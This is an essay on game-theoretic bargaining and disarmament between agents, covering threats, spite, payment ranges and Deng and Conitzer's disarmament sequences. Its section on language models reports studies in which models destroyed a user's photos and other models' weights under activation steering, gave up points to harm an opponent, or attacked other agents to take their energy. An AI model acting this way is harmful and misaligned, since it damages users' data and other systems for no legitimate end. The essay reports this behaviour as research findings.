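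An agreement can still benefit both agents if threats are sometimes carried out. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton gives several reasons why rational agents might fail to settle. They may hide how willing they are to fight, be unable to commit to a peaceful settlement, or have bound themselves to incompatible demands before learning what the other would insist on. Let f be the probability that the talks fail and both agents carry out their threats. A then expects 3.5 - 4.5f and B expects 0.5 - 4.5f, because each gets 4.5 less at the disagreement point than in a settlement. A ban makes the talks unnecessary and gives each agent 2. A signs without compensation if f is above 1/3. For smaller values of f, B has to pay A, and both gain if the payment is between 1.5 - 4.5f and 1.5 + 4.5f. With f = 0.1, this is between 1.05 and 1.95. Negotiations over the ban must be less likely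 to fail than the talks it replaces.

Maintaining a threat may also cost something even if nobody uses it, as it did for the students who bought weapons in the arms race experiment. If each agent spends k to maintain its threat, a ban saves each of them k. A then accepts a payment above 1.5 - k, and B will pay up to 1.5 + k. If k is above 1.5, A signs without compensation.

The agents may also be unable to pay each other. Without side payments, Nash's solution for the hot-dog vendors is to toss a coin for the beach. They then earn 420 and 140 dollars on average, 120 less in total than with payments. In the example with A and B, a threat can then only make the other agent hold back. B's threat of 2 is too weak for that, because A gains 3 by acting. The payoffs are therefore 3 and -1, as they were when only A could do harm, and A still refuses a ban unless B can offer another kind of concession.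 If each agent's threat is strong enough to restrict the other, as in the original example, neither needs compensation.

### Paying for disarmament rewards building threats

*Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??*, a post by the pseudonymous writer Diffractor, argues that the coco value encourages everyone to invent ever nastier ways to hurt others, in order to influence negotiations rather than to use them. For example, if an agent acquires an option that costs it nothing and that its opponent would pay 1,000 dollars to avoid, the coco value lets the agent demand 500 dollars for not using it.

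Suppose A and B are still unarmed and each gets 2. Either could build a device that, when used, takes 5 from the other agent and 1 from its owner. Having the device shifts the difference by 4, so it is worth 2 to its owner whether or not the other agent has one too. If a device costs 1.5 to build, both agents build one. Their threats then cancel out, and each is left with 2 - 1.5 = 0.5. An agreement not to build the devices would have gained each agent 1.5. Once the money is spent, agreeing to give up the devices gains them nothing, unless the talks may fail or the devices need maintenance.

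Diffractor traces the problem to the axiom that losing an action can never raise a player's value. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. A driver whose car has no steering wheel does well, because any sensible opponent swerves. If somebody fits a steering wheel, the opponent can demand that the driver swerve some of the time. It may make sense to concede something to an agent that cannot help doing harm, but it doesn't follow that one should concede as much to an agent that has other options.

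The post therefore proposes a disagreement point where each agent's fallback strategy is its best response to the other's, judged by what it would get if the talks really failed. The agents then split the gain from agreeing equally, as before. In the example, harming B after a breakdown would lower A's payoff by 1 and bring it no benefit, so A would not do it. Neither agent would harm the other, each would get 2, and A would gain nothing from being able to inflict more harm than B.

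But some games have several equilibria, and the post offers no principled way to choose between them. If a fallback strategy can include a plan to punish, the agents could also fall back on the equilibrium where only A plans to punish, with payoffs of 3 and -1. The gain from agreeing is 2, so A ends up with 4 and B with 0, which is even better for A than the coco value. Avoiding this would require allowing only subgame perfect equilibria. The post also leaves open how to extend the proposal to more than two agents, since what a coalition can achieve depends on whether everyone else cooperates, fights, or acts separately.

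Another problem, which a reader raised in a comment under the post, is that an agent that knows the rule has an incentive to change its preferences before bargaining starts. The rule ignores threats made for advantage, but it still has to account for a real wish to harm. If A made itself want to harm B, harming B would be what it would actually do without an agreement. The disagreement point would then be 1 for A and -3 for B, and A would again end up with 4.

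### A model of spite

Suppose an agent tries to maximise its own payoff minus s times the other agent's payoff. With s = 0, it cares only about its own payoff. With s = 0.5, it would give up half a unit to make the other lose one. With s = 1, it cares only about how far ahead it is. In Nash's model, agents choose their threats as if s were 1, because only the difference between the two payoffs affects what they can extract. A bargainer and a spiteful agent may therefore make identical threats, though the bargainer has no wish to carry them out.

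An agent with s above c/h = 0.2 gains by punishing, but it gains just as much by doing harm without provocation. Its threats then no longer deter the other agent, which suffers the harm either way. If both agents have s above 0.2, both act and do harm, and each gets a payoff of 2 - 5 - 1 = -4.

If the two agents ban the harmful actions, each one's payoff rises by 6, from -4 to 2. Each dislikes the other's gain, which lowers its utility by 6 × s, so its utility rises by 6 × (1 - s) overall. Both therefore gain from the ban as long as s is below 1. An agent with s = 0.9 would give up 4.50 of its own payoff to inflict a loss of 5, but it would still sign, because the ban protects it as much as it protects its enemy. To keep such an agent from breaking the agreement, the penalty must be larger than what it would gain by doing harm.

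Unequal powers change this result. Suppose again that A can inflict 5 and B only 2, and that both will do harm if they reach no agreement. A ban raises A's payoff from -1 to 2 and B's from -4 to 2. A's utility changes by 3 - 6s, so A refuses if s exceeds 0.5, while B refuses only if its own s exceeds 2. A would refuse at lower values of s if B were not going to harm it. B's weapon has c/h = 0.5, so spite alone makes B use it only if B's s exceeds 0.5. If B's s is lower and B has not committed to do harm, B would not harm A even without a ban, so the ban would only stop A from doing harm that it wants to do.

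### Buying off a spiteful agent

With a payment t from B to A, the ban raises A's payoff by 3 + t and B's by 6 - t. If both agents have s = 0.6, A signs if

3 + t > 0.6 × (6 - t),

or t above 0.375. B signs if 6 - t > 0.6 × (3 + t), or t below 2.625. Any payment between these limits makes the agreement attractive to both.

The table shows how spite narrows the range of acceptable payments. A negative payment means that A would pay B.

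| s of both agents | Lowest payment A accepts | Highest payment B makes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | -3 | 6 |
| 0.6 | 0.375 | 2.625 |
| 0.9 | 1.26 | 1.74 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

At s = 1, the range shrinks to a single payment, which makes neither agent strictly better off. This is the payment of 1.5 from Nash's model, because agents with s = 1 care only about the difference between them, and a payment of 1.5 keeps that difference the same as at the disagreement point.

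If the agents differ in how spiteful they are, the condition for a deal is that

(A's s) × (B's s) < 1.

The ban adds a fixed 9 to the parties' total payoff, and the payment only determines how they split that 9. A accepts only if its share is more than A's s times B's share, and B accepts only if its share is more than B's s times A's share. Both conditions can hold only if the product of the two s values is below 1. For example, if A's s is 1.5, A would accept a larger loss than it causes B, but it can still reach a deal if B's s is 0.6. The payment from B must then fall in the narrow range between 2.40 and 2.625.

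Clifton makes the same point about AI systems in general terms. Spite partly offsets what an agent loses in a conflict, so there are fewer settlements that both sides prefer to fighting. Hidden information or incompatible commitments are then more likely to cause a breakdown. A purely spiteful agent acts as if its only goal were to minimise the other's utility, so no settlement can satisfy both. Clifton considers this extreme quite unlikely. He also describes an "unforgiving" agent, which would rather punish the other side indefinitely than accept anything but its preferred settlement. Such an agent may turn down generous compensation without being spiteful.

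### Telling a bargainer from a spiteful agent

Asking an agent for its reasons is not very informative, because a spiteful agent can claim to want a deterrent and a bargainer can pretend to be vindictive to seem more dangerous. People may not know their own motives either. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* quotes a review by Jackson, Choi and Gelfand (2019), which found that people often justify revenge as deterrence. But when they decide how severe a punishment should be, they focus more on matching the offence than on preventing future harm.

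An agent's actions reveal more about its motive when it has nothing to gain from a threat. A bargainer benefits from a threat only if the other side knows about it and can still give way. It therefore has no reason to do costly harm in secret, or after its last encounter with anyone who might hear of it, whereas a spiteful agent does. Harm in public is harder to interpret, because the agent may be building a reputation.

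Another test is to compare the payment A would accept from B for signing with the payment it would accept from a third party. A bargainer that stands to lose 1.5 by signing wants 1.5 from either. A spiteful agent also values the harm that paying does to B, so it asks for less when B pays. With s = 0.6 and harm as the default, A wants 0.375 from B but 0.6 from a third party. The ratio of the third-party payment to B's payment is 1.6, and in this model it is always 1 + s. The test also works for an agent that is both spiteful and bargaining for advantage, provided it answers honestly or the offers are real.

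One can also offer A a substitute that preserves its bargaining position but does less damage when used. A bargainer should be willing to consider it, whereas a spiteful agent would object because it does less damage.

### Experiments on spite in people

Economists have let people destroy each other's money when they could not earn anything by doing so. In *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others' Incomes?*, Zizzo and Oswald (2001) gave participants unequal amounts of money, partly through betting and partly through arbitrary gifts. Participants could then pay to "burn" other people's money, at a price of 0.02 to 0.25 per unit destroyed. Most burned at least some.

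In the model, the price of destroying one unit is c/h. Somebody who pays 0.25 has an s of at least 0.25, so they would do harm unprovoked in the example, where the price is 0.2. However, richer participants lost more to burning, and many burners seemed to care whether others deserved what they had. A single fixed s does not capture this, because a person who resents undeserved wealth may have no wish to harm somebody poorer. An agreement between such people might be easier to reach if it began by reducing an inequality that one of them considers unfair.

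In *The Pleasure of Being Nasty*, Abbink and Sadrieh (2009) largely separated the wish to harm from the wish for a stronger threat. Two players each received some money and simultaneously decided how much of the other's to destroy, with no material benefit to themselves. They destroyed money in almost 40 percent of decisions when they did not have to fear retaliation, but much less often when the victim could tell who was responsible. Harm that nobody can trace is useless as a threat, so bargaining power cannot explain it. The result also suggests that fear of exposure restrains many people who would otherwise do harm, and that an agreement may fail if one side can break it anonymously.

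People can punish out of spite as well as to support cooperation. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran a public goods game in 16 participant pools. Players could pay one token to remove three from another group member. In every pool, some people punished members who had contributed at least as much as the punisher had. This was rare in a few pools, but in others it was about as heavy as the punishment of those who contributed less. Where it was common, allowing punishment raised contributions much less. The case for keeping a threat that supports cooperation is therefore weaker in such groups, because people who cooperate also get punished.

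Not all of this punishment came from a constant wish to harm. Participants punished for contributing little could not see who had punished them, and may have taken revenge on the high contributors they suspected. The stakes in all three experiments were also small. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, a general preference for seriously harming others, whatever they have done, is rare in humans, while a preference for punishing perceived wrongdoing is ubiquitous. Anyone designing an agreement between people should therefore expect vengefulness more often than a general wish to harm.

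### How AI systems could become spiteful

According to *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (Cook, 2025), the Center on Long-Term Risk's research mainly aims to reduce conflict and promote cooperation in interactions involving powerful AI systems. The organisation counts an agent as spiteful if it intrinsically wants to frustrate others' preferences, at least under some conditions. This includes vengeful agents and agents that want to harm only members of a certain group. A vengeful agent may have s = 0 until somebody wrongs it and a high s afterwards. It does no harm unprovoked, but its threats are credible without any formal commitment.

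The Center suggests four ways in which training could produce such preferences. One is that spite may help an agent as a commitment device. If others believe that the agent will accept large losses to hurt them, they give in more often, and training then reinforces the spiteful preference. This requires that others can observe or at least infer the agent's preferences.

Training may also reward harm directly. If developers keep whichever agent scores highest in a group, each agent can improve its chances by lowering the others' scores. An agent that learns to maximise its lead over a single opponent in effect has s = 1, the value at which equally strong agents no longer gain from a mutual ban. Clifton compares this to evolutionary models, in which selection for relative success can favour animals that sacrifice some of their own fitness to harm others.

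A system that learns from human behaviour may instead copy people who retaliate even when they gain nothing from it. Finally, a useful habit may generalise badly. Suppose agents in training all cooperate because each would punish a defection forever. Nobody defects, so nobody carries out the punishment, and training never corrects its excessive severity. One of these agents may later meet a real defection and punish it without limit.

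To reduce these pressures, the Center proposes that developers:

- select agents for their absolute scores instead of their rank;
- reward agents to some extent for benefiting others;
- replace zero-sum games in training with other tasks that teach the same skills;
- filter out spiteful examples from the behaviour that a system is to imitate;
- search for situations that provoke spiteful behaviour and penalise it.

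Developers would still want some agents to punish uncooperative behaviour, so they need a test that distinguishes punishing to deter from punishing for its own sake. They would also want to know whether the changes make their systems less competitive.

The Center is unsure how much these measures would achieve. An agent that others believe is less spiteful might get worse deals from them. The Center expects this effect to be small, because other agents may not know how the training changed the agent's preferences, or may have chosen their own commitments without considering those preferences. It thinks reducing spite is only moderately more likely to do good than harm. It also expects the measures to matter most if developers fail to give a system the goals they intended, which is when they have the least control over its goals. An early tendency to harm others might disappear as the system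 develops, or it might become a lasting goal, and nobody can yet predict which.

### Measurements in language models

Researchers have recently begun to look for related behaviour in language models. *neuralFOMO* (2025), for example, tests for envy-like preferences in games with several agents. In one transcript, Qwen-3-30B starts with a cooperative option, but after its opponent makes an aggressive move, it gives up four points to lower the opponent's score. In the model of spite, this choice implies that s is larger than 4 divided by the opponent's loss. However, Qwen acted after a provocation and took relative position into account, so vengefulness or competitiveness would explain the choice just as well as a general wish to harm. A single transcript is also weak evidence of how often a model behaves this way.

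Harmful choices that bring no benefit are more direct evidence of a wish to harm. *The Pain Axis* (2026) reports how often a language model chose to destroy something when it could have done nothing. If the model loses nothing by causing harm, any s above 0 should make it choose harm. Under normal conditions, the model never chose to delete a user's photos or another model's weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned. These results count against a general wish to harm in that setting. But they don't rule out retaliation, and the model may have avoided deletion because its training discouraged destructive actions.

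The rates rose when the researchers steered the model by shifting its internal activity in a chosen direction as it made the decision. When steered towards pain, it deleted the user's photos in 75 percent of cases and the other model's weights in 58 percent, compared with 13 and 21 percent when steered in a random direction. It also deleted its own weights more often, in 75 percent of cases when steered towards pain and 5 percent without steering. That looks more like general destructiveness than spite, since a spiteful agent has no reason to destroy itself when it could do nothing instead.

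Models may also do harm because they gain from it. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) placed pairs of agents in a simulation where they ran out of energy and could take it from each other by attacking. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, attacked in 83.3 percent of trials. When the prompt described the situation as a game, the rate fell to 16.7 percent. Five other models, from OpenAI and Anthropic, never attacked under either prompt. All the attack and sharing rates are multiples of one sixth, which suggests very few trials per condition. In a transcript, the attacking agent's stated reason is that it needs the energy to survive. An agent with s = 0 would also attack if it expected to gain more than it lost by attacking. Compensating such an agent with energy should therefore stop it from attacking, whereas a spiteful agent might attack even when it had plenty.

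None of these measurements gives a value of s that one could use in the calculations for an agreement. To get one, an experimenter would have to vary how much of its own payoff the model must give up to do harm, and find the point at which it stops doing so. The estimate would also have to allow for mistakes, because a model that misreads the payoffs may do harm without spite. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar method for other preferences. It uses choices in three games to estimate how much weight a model places on money relative to other considerations, and separately estimates how imperfectly the model turns its preferences into choices. A similar analysis for spite would need games in which doing harm lowers the model's payoff, gains it nothing in return, and sometimes goes unseen by the victim.

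## Choosing what to give up and in what order

Two agents that both want an agreement still have to settle what each gives up and who goes first. The order matters if they can't disarm at the same time, because the second agent may exploit the first once it has disarmed. Deng and Conitzer model this problem as a game with two stages. In the disarmament stage, the players take turns either removing some of their own actions for good or removing nothing. The stage ends as soon as a player removes nothing. The players then choose simultaneously from the actions they have left.

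A player can wait for the other to disarm, then stop the process and exploit its advantage. A workable sequence has to make this unprofitable at every step.

### Giving up the temptation before the weapon

Deng and Conitzer's main example is a prisoner's dilemma with a third action, called Painful. The table gives Row's payoff first.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects | Column plays Painful |
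|---|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 | 0.1, 0 |
| Row defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Row plays Painful | 0, 0.1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 |

Defecting does better than either alternative whatever the other player does, so both defect and each gets 1. It doesn't help if only one player makes a commitment, since the other would still defect. But the players can reach 3 each in two steps:

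1. Row removes Defect. Column would still defect if they played now. Row would then get 0 by cooperating and 0.5 by playing Painful, so it would play Painful, and each player would get 0.5.
2. Column removes Defect. Both players now have only Cooperate and Painful. Cooperating yields 3 instead of 0 if the other cooperates, and 0.1 instead of 0 if the other plays Painful. Both therefore cooperate, and each gets 3.

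Column could stop after step 1, but it would then get 0.5 instead of 3. Row can foresee that Column will continue, so Row takes the first step even though stopping there would leave both players worse off than at the start.

The sequence works only because Row keeps Painful. If Row could only cooperate after step 1, Column would defect and get 4. At the start, Painful is an empty threat, since Row always does better by defecting. But once Row has given up Defect, Painful is its best reply to a defection, so Row doesn't have to bind itself to the threat.

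A negotiator who wanted to remove the most destructive action first would probably choose Painful, which leaves both players with 0 if both use it. Removing it first would turn the game into an ordinary prisoner's dilemma and leave the players stuck at 1 each. Once both have removed Defect, they can give up Painful too, but they don't need to, because neither has a reason to use it.

### The security-level rule

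To check a proposed sequence, one looks at the player whose turn it is and asks what it could guarantee itself by stopping. Deng and Conitzer prove that a sequence can be part of a Nash equilibrium exactly when, at every turn,

the mover's security level in the remaining game ≤ the mover's payoff at the end of the sequence.

Deng and Conitzer (2018), in *Disarmament Games with Resources*, explicitly state the further condition that the final outcome must be an equilibrium of the remaining game. Otherwise, a player would deviate from it at the last moment.

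If a player's security level were higher than its final payoff, the player would do better to stop and play safe than to continue. If this never happens, both players can carry out the sequence, each planning to stop at once and hold the other to its security level if the other departs from it. Neither player then gains by departing, so neither has to carry out the punishment.

In the example with Painful, the sequence passes easily:

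| Actions removed so far | Player to move | Security level | Payoff at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Row | 0.5 | 3 |
| Row's Defect | Column | 0.5 | 3 |
| Both players' Defect | Row | 0.1 | 3 |

In the first two rows, the mover can guarantee itself 0.5 by defecting, because the worst the other player can do is answer with Painful. In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, Column could guarantee itself 4 after Row had removed Defect, which is more than 3, so Column would stop. Row would foresee this and keep Defect.

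Players judge each step by the payoff at the end of the sequence, not the payoff at the previous step, so a sequence may pass through positions that both players dislike. Requiring each step to improve on the one before would rule out the sequence that leads to 3 each.

### Limiting an action little by little

Players in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma can still disarm if they do it gradually. Deng and Conitzer let each player lower the highest probability with which it may defect. Let x be a player's own limit and y the other player's limit. Defecting always yields more than cooperating, so both defect as often as their limits allow, and the player expects

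3 + x - 3y.

Each player gets 1 when both limits are 1, and 3 when both are 0. A player that lowers its limit by 0.1 loses 0.1 and raises the other player's payoff by 0.3.

A fixed timetable of such reductions fails because the player who has to make the last one gains nothing in return, so that player won't make it. The reduction before it then becomes the last, and the same reasoning applies to that one and to every earlier reduction.

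Deng and Conitzer solve this by having the players toss a biased coin after every step. With probability δ, the coin ends the process and the players play the game with their current limits. Otherwise they continue, so nobody ever knows that a step will be the last. Suppose that a player keeps a share g of its previous limit at each of its steps. Following the schedule is then in both players' interest if δ is at most 2/3 and

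1/(3(1 - δ)) ≤ g < 1.

With δ = 0.1, g must be at least 0.37. The table shows what the players expect at the start if each halves its limit on every turn.

| Probability that the coin ends the process after a step | First player to disarm | Second player to disarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.43 | 2.76 |
| 0.01 | 2.93 | 2.97 |

Both players expect far more than the 1 they would get without disarming. The first to disarm still takes a risk, because the process ends right after the first step with probability δ. That player then has a limit of 0.5 against the other's 1 and gets 3 + 0.5 - 3 = 0.5.

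Large steps carry a different danger, because they can give the other player an incentive to end the process. If the first player lowered its limit from 1 to 0.2 in one step, the second could stop and get 3 + 1 - 0.6 = 3.4, which is more than it would get from full cooperation.

A limit on a probability is harder to verify than the removal of an action, since a single defection is consistent with any limit above 0. Deng and Conitzer suggest tying the action to an outside event. If 30 percent of days are cloudy, a player that cannot defect on cloudy days can defect at most 70 percent of the time. A probability can also represent a quantity, such as the share of its budget that a company spends on hostile advertising, which an inspector can check in the accounts.

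The players may also do better by stopping halfway. If a player that defects against a cooperator gets 12 instead of 4, limits of 1/2 on both players give each of them 4, compared with 3 for full cooperation, so the best target in this game is a limit rather than a ban. Deng and Conitzer's schedule first lowers one player's limit from 1 to 8/11, because a larger reduction would let the other player get more than 4 by stopping. The limits then approach 1/2.

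Gradual disarmament may fall short of the best result even when both players want to reach it. Lockwood and Thomas, in *Gradualism and irreversibility*, analyse two players who can raise their level of cooperation over time but never lower it. If payoffs are smooth, cooperation rises and then levels off below the efficient level, however little the players discount the future. This is probably because, near the efficient level, a player loses nearly as much from taking a further step as they gain from the other's matching step, so even a short wait for the other makes the step unattractive. In Deng and Conitzer's dilemma, by contrast, each player gains three times as much from the other's step as they lose from their own, all the way down to 0, and the players collect their payoffs only once, at the end.

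### What a search for a sequence can achieve

In game theory, a folk theorem is a result showing that equilibria can support nearly every reasonable outcome. The best-known one concerns games that the same players repeat indefinitely. Deng and Conitzer prove one for gradual limits in two-player games played only once. For any pair of payoffs that the game can produce and that gives each player more than its initial security level, some schedule of limits leads to an equilibrium in which each player gets at least its payoff in that pair.

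The proof also shows how to find the schedule. On each turn, a player lowers its limits until the other's security level equals the other's target payoff, then waits for the other to do the same. A computer can work out each reduction efficiently. The exact schedule may be infinitely long, but the players can get within a given distance of the target in a number of rounds proportional to the accuracy required.

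The search is much harder if the players can only remove whole actions. Deng and Conitzer show that deciding whether any sequence leads to a given outcome is NP-complete. A computer can quickly check a proposed solution, but no known method finds one quickly in every case, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. The problem is NP-complete even if the players may make only three removals in total. With two, it is easy, because each player has only one turn to remove all the actions they will give up.

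These results concern the hardest cases. When an agreement covers only a handful of actions, a mediator can try every order by computer. In larger negotiations, one party or an outside expert can propose a sequence and the other party can check it, which is much easier than finding one. Checking requires calculating one security level per turn, and it doesn't depend on trusting whoever proposed the sequence. The parties may also be able to avoid the problem by making their concessions divisible.

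The folk theorem shows which outcomes are possible, but not which one the players will choose. Deng and Conitzer point out that there is always an equilibrium in which nobody disarms. The players must also agree on a target, and Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, consider this requirement the main limit of such theorems. In the game of chicken, for instance, each driver may expect the other to swerve. Neither then sees an agreement to take turns as an improvement, although it would be better than a crash. Each also has a reason to claim to expect the other to swerve, even if they don't.

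### Giving up weapons instead of actions

A country that scraps a missile gives up every plan that uses it. It can't easily give up just one of those plans, such as firing that missile while keeping all others in reserve. With ten weapons, there are 1,024 combinations a country could use, and giving up one weapon removes half of them. The option of using no weapons always remains. *Disarmament Games with Resources* therefore has players remove resources. It also assumes that the effects of different resources add up.

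In its first example, each of two players has a tempting resource and a free weapon. Using the tempting resource gains the owner 1 and costs the other player 2. Using the free weapon gains the owner nothing and costs the other 2. Without disarmament, the best equilibrium is for both to use only the tempting resource, which leaves each with -1. They can reach 0 each in three steps:

1. The first player gives up its tempting resource and keeps its weapon.
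2. The second player gives up both of its resources.
3. The first player gives up its weapon.

If the second player stopped after step 1, it could gain 1 from its tempting resource but lose 2 to the first player's weapon, so it could guarantee itself only -1. If the first player gave up both resources at once, the second could keep its tempting resource and get 1. Giving up both weapons first also fails, because whichever player then gave up its tempting resource first could not punish the other for keeping its own.

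The same model fits A and B, with launches as the tempting resource and patent suits as the weapon. Suppose e = 4, so both would be better off with a ban on launches, which gives each 0. If A gives up launching but keeps its right to sue, B's security level is 3 - 5 = -2, which is worse than the 0 it gets under a ban, so B should give up launching too. If A also gives up its right to sue, B can guarantee itself 3 and has no reason to give up launching.

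But the security level doesn't depend on whether A would want to sue, and without a commitment A wouldn't. Deng and Conitzer therefore give a stricter version of the rule for subgame perfect equilibrium. It replaces the security level with what a player can guarantee itself against an opponent that never harms itself by using a resource. B can then guarantee itself 3, so the sequence fails. It would pass if suing did A no harm, as with the weapon in the first example, or if A had committed to suing.

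Without a credible weapon, A and B can still proceed gradually if they can divide their launches, for instance by region. Suppose A gives up a quarter of its launch. If B then stops, it gains 3 and loses 4 × 0.75 = 3, so it gets 0, the same as at the end of the process. If A gave up more than a quarter, B would do better by stopping. In general, at each step an agent must keep at least b/e of what it has left, here 3/4. After ten such steps by each, both have 5.6 percent of their launches left and a payoff of about -0.06. Smaller steps would make continuing better for B than stopping, and the coin would again deal with the last step.

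Deng and Conitzer's own example of this kind uses only the tempting resource, for which the corresponding ratio is 1/2, so the players can halve what they have left on every turn. They prove that removing resources gradually works for any number of players and any feasible payoffs above the security levels. The number of steps needed grows only with the logarithm of the accuracy required. But no schedule can make a player use a resource that harms that player, because the player can always leave it unused.

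For two players with divisible resources, they also describe the order that takes the fewest rounds:

- A player keeps resources that bring it no gain until its last round, since their only value is to punish the other.
- Among resources that benefit their owner and harm the other, it first gives up those with the largest gain to itself per unit of harm to the other.

Giving up a harmful project lowers its owner's temptation to stop by the amount of the gain, but it also lowers the owner's power to punish by the amount of the harm. If A has one project that gains it 3 and harms B by 4, and another that gains it 1 and harms B by 4, A should give up the first one first. Giving up either reduces A's power to punish B by the same amount, but giving up the first removes three times as much temptation.

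If resources are indivisible, the search is NP-complete again, even when the target is the outcome with the highest total payoff. In the proof for three rounds, the first player has to give up items whose values add up to a particular number, because giving up too much would leave it unable to punish the other player and giving up too little would later tempt it to stop. With three rounds and values that are whole numbers of moderate size, standard methods can still solve the problem. With more than two players, finding the shortest schedule is hard even if resources are divisible and each player has only one.

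### When mutual threats leave no safe first step

Both versions of the rule assume that, once somebody stops, the players act simultaneously and without new threats. In the original example with e = 1, A and B want to give up their suits so that both can launch and get 2. If A disarms first, B can guarantee itself 3 - 1 = 2 by stopping, so the rule is only just satisfied. But if B can commit to suing, A will hold back and B will get 3, so B will stop.

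Smaller steps don't help here. A threat restricts the other agent only while the harm is larger than 3, so one agent has to lose its effective threat first. The other can then stop, keep its own threat, and get 3 instead of 2. Ending the process at random doesn't change this, since stopping at this point is better for that agent than anything that could follow. Agents with binding threats therefore have to give them up together, or make each promise depend on the other.

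### Knowing that nobody will lose

Even if both agents disarm at the same moment, they may disagree about whether they will gain, because they may have different expectations of how they would otherwise have played. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld look for disarmaments that are certain to leave no player worse off and that make at least one player better off in at least one case that could arise. They call such a change to a game a safe Pareto improvement.

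The proof that a change is safe relies on two assumptions:

- Players never use a strictly dominated action, and removing such an action doesn't change how they play. One can repeat this until no dominated actions are left, which gives the reduced game.
- Players treat two games alike if the games differ only in the names of the actions and in the scale on which they measure each player's payoffs.

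Under these assumptions, a disarmament can be safe in two ways. The first is that every outcome of the new reduced game is at least as good for everyone as every outcome of the old one. The second is that the two reduced games have the same structure and each outcome of the new one is at least as good for everyone as its counterpart in the old one. In both cases, some outcome must be strictly better for somebody. The second way doesn't require anyone to predict which outcome the players will reach.

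To illustrate the second way, Sauerberg and Oesterheld imagine Alice, a contract lawyer, who negotiates with Bob. Each can make a low, medium, or high demand. Alice can also put loopholes into the contract, and Bob can insist on a simple contract to limit the damage. Loopholes always benefit Alice, so Bob expects them and insists on a simple contract. If Alice credibly promises not to use them, Bob can accept a more flexible, complicated contract. They still have to bargain over their demands, but for every pair of demands each now gets exactly 1 more:

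| Demands (Alice, Bob) | Loopholes, simple contract | No loopholes, complicated contract |
|---|---|---|
| Low, low | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| Medium, medium | 4, 4 | 5, 5 |
| High, low | 6, 2 | 7, 3 |
| High, high | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

Alice therefore gains by giving up an action that she would always have used, and Bob doesn't have to give up anything. In this example, though, the improvement is certain only if Bob at least slightly prefers a complicated contract to a simple one. In the full payoff table, once the loopholes are gone, he gets the same from both, so he has no reason to refuse the simple one.

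When e = 1, giving up the harmful actions is safe for both A and B only if they have already bound themselves to their threats. In that case, holding back is dominant, and the game reduces to a single outcome in which each gets 0. Without the harmful actions, it reduces to one in which each gets 2. If they have not bound themselves, a plan to punish isn't strictly dominated, since it doesn't lower a player's payoff as long as the other holds back. The reduced game still contains the outcome in which only A plans to punish and gets 3, so an agreement that gives A 2 is not safe for A.

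This test applies to a whole package of removals, while the security-level rule applies to the steps. In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, removing Defect on both sides raises the payoffs from 1 each to 3 each, so it is safe. No sequence of whole removals leads to that outcome, but the players can reach it if each promises not to defect on condition that the other makes the same promise. In the example with Painful, removing Painful alone fails the test because both players still defect and neither gains.

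Checking the first kind of safety is quick, but checking the second is as hard as the graph isomorphism problem, which is to decide whether two networks are the same apart from the names of their points. Computer scientists generally believe that this problem is between easy and NP-complete problems in difficulty. Checking the second kind is this hard even when there are two players and only one gives up a single action. Deciding whether a game has any safe disarmament is NP-complete, even if only one player is to disarm. As with sequences, it is therefore easier to check a particular proposal than to search for one.

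### How far to trust the two assumptions

*Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) calls the two assumptions plausible in many settings. There is evidence against both if payoffs are measured in money or points. People in public goods experiments contribute even though withholding earns them more. They may care about fairness as well as money, in which case contributing isn't dominated. The designer of an agreement therefore has to know what the parties value before removing any of their actions as dominated.

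The second assumption is doubtful for language models. In the simulation where agents could take energy from each other, GPT-4o attacked far less often when the prompt called the situation a game. That result comes from few trials with an old model. But if describing a situation differently can affect play that much, two games with the same structure may well have different outcomes.

Safe improvements of a simple kind are also rare in games without a special structure. Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 games of each size from three to nine actions per player, with payoffs drawn at random. In 7.5 percent of them, the players could agree on a single plan that was at least as good for both as anything that might otherwise happen. (Settling the dispute through a substitute game, combined with payments, raised the share of games with a safe improvement to 46 percent.)

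They did not test disarmament, but the figure of 7.5 percent is an upper limit on how often safe disarmament is possible in these games. If disarming makes both players better off whatever they would have done, the original game must contain an outcome at least that good for both, and they could agree on that outcome instead. The other kind of safe disarmament requires some payoffs to match exactly, which almost never happens when payoffs are random. Real threat games are not random, and the harmful action makes it more likely that both players have something to gain, but a designer still shouldn't expect every conflict to have a safe disarmament.

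### Checking a draft agreement for errors

Someone who has to approve a draft can look for the following mistakes:

- **The weapon goes before the temptation.** The first to disarm then has no answer if the other stops.
- **The protection is a threat that its owner wouldn't carry out.** The draft should be checked with the stricter version of the rule, unless the owner has bound itself.
- **A single step is too large.** An agent that gives up half its launch when e = 4 and b = 3 lets the other gain 1 by stopping.
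- **Everybody knows which step is the last.** The agent that has to take it may as well refuse, unless keeping the action no longer benefits it.
- **The agreement leaves a tempting action available at the end.** If A and B agree not to launch when e = 4 but keep the ability to do so, each still gains 3 by launching.
- **The draft bans one form of harm and ignores substitutes.** The security levels must include every action that remains, such as a price war.
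- **One agent can't see whether the other has disarmed.** Deng and Conitzer assume that it can, and leave imperfect observation to later work.
- **The agents can rearm.** *Welfare Diplomacy* (2023), which adapts the board game Diplomacy to test cooperation between language models, shows what this costs. Players who wait until the last winter to disband their armies run no risk that somebody will rebuild, but they earn welfare points only in the final round. Those who disband earlier earn more, provided that the others can coordinate to punish anyone who rebuilds and attacks.

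## Making the promise binding

A and B may agree on what to give up and still break the agreement later. Whoever drafts it has to settle how it will bind them, and the choices come up in roughly this order:

1. Does each agent promise on its own, or only on condition that the other makes the same promise?
2. Does each agent lose the ability to do harm, or keep it and pay a penalty for using it?
3. Does the other agent check before play begins, or look for breaches afterwards?

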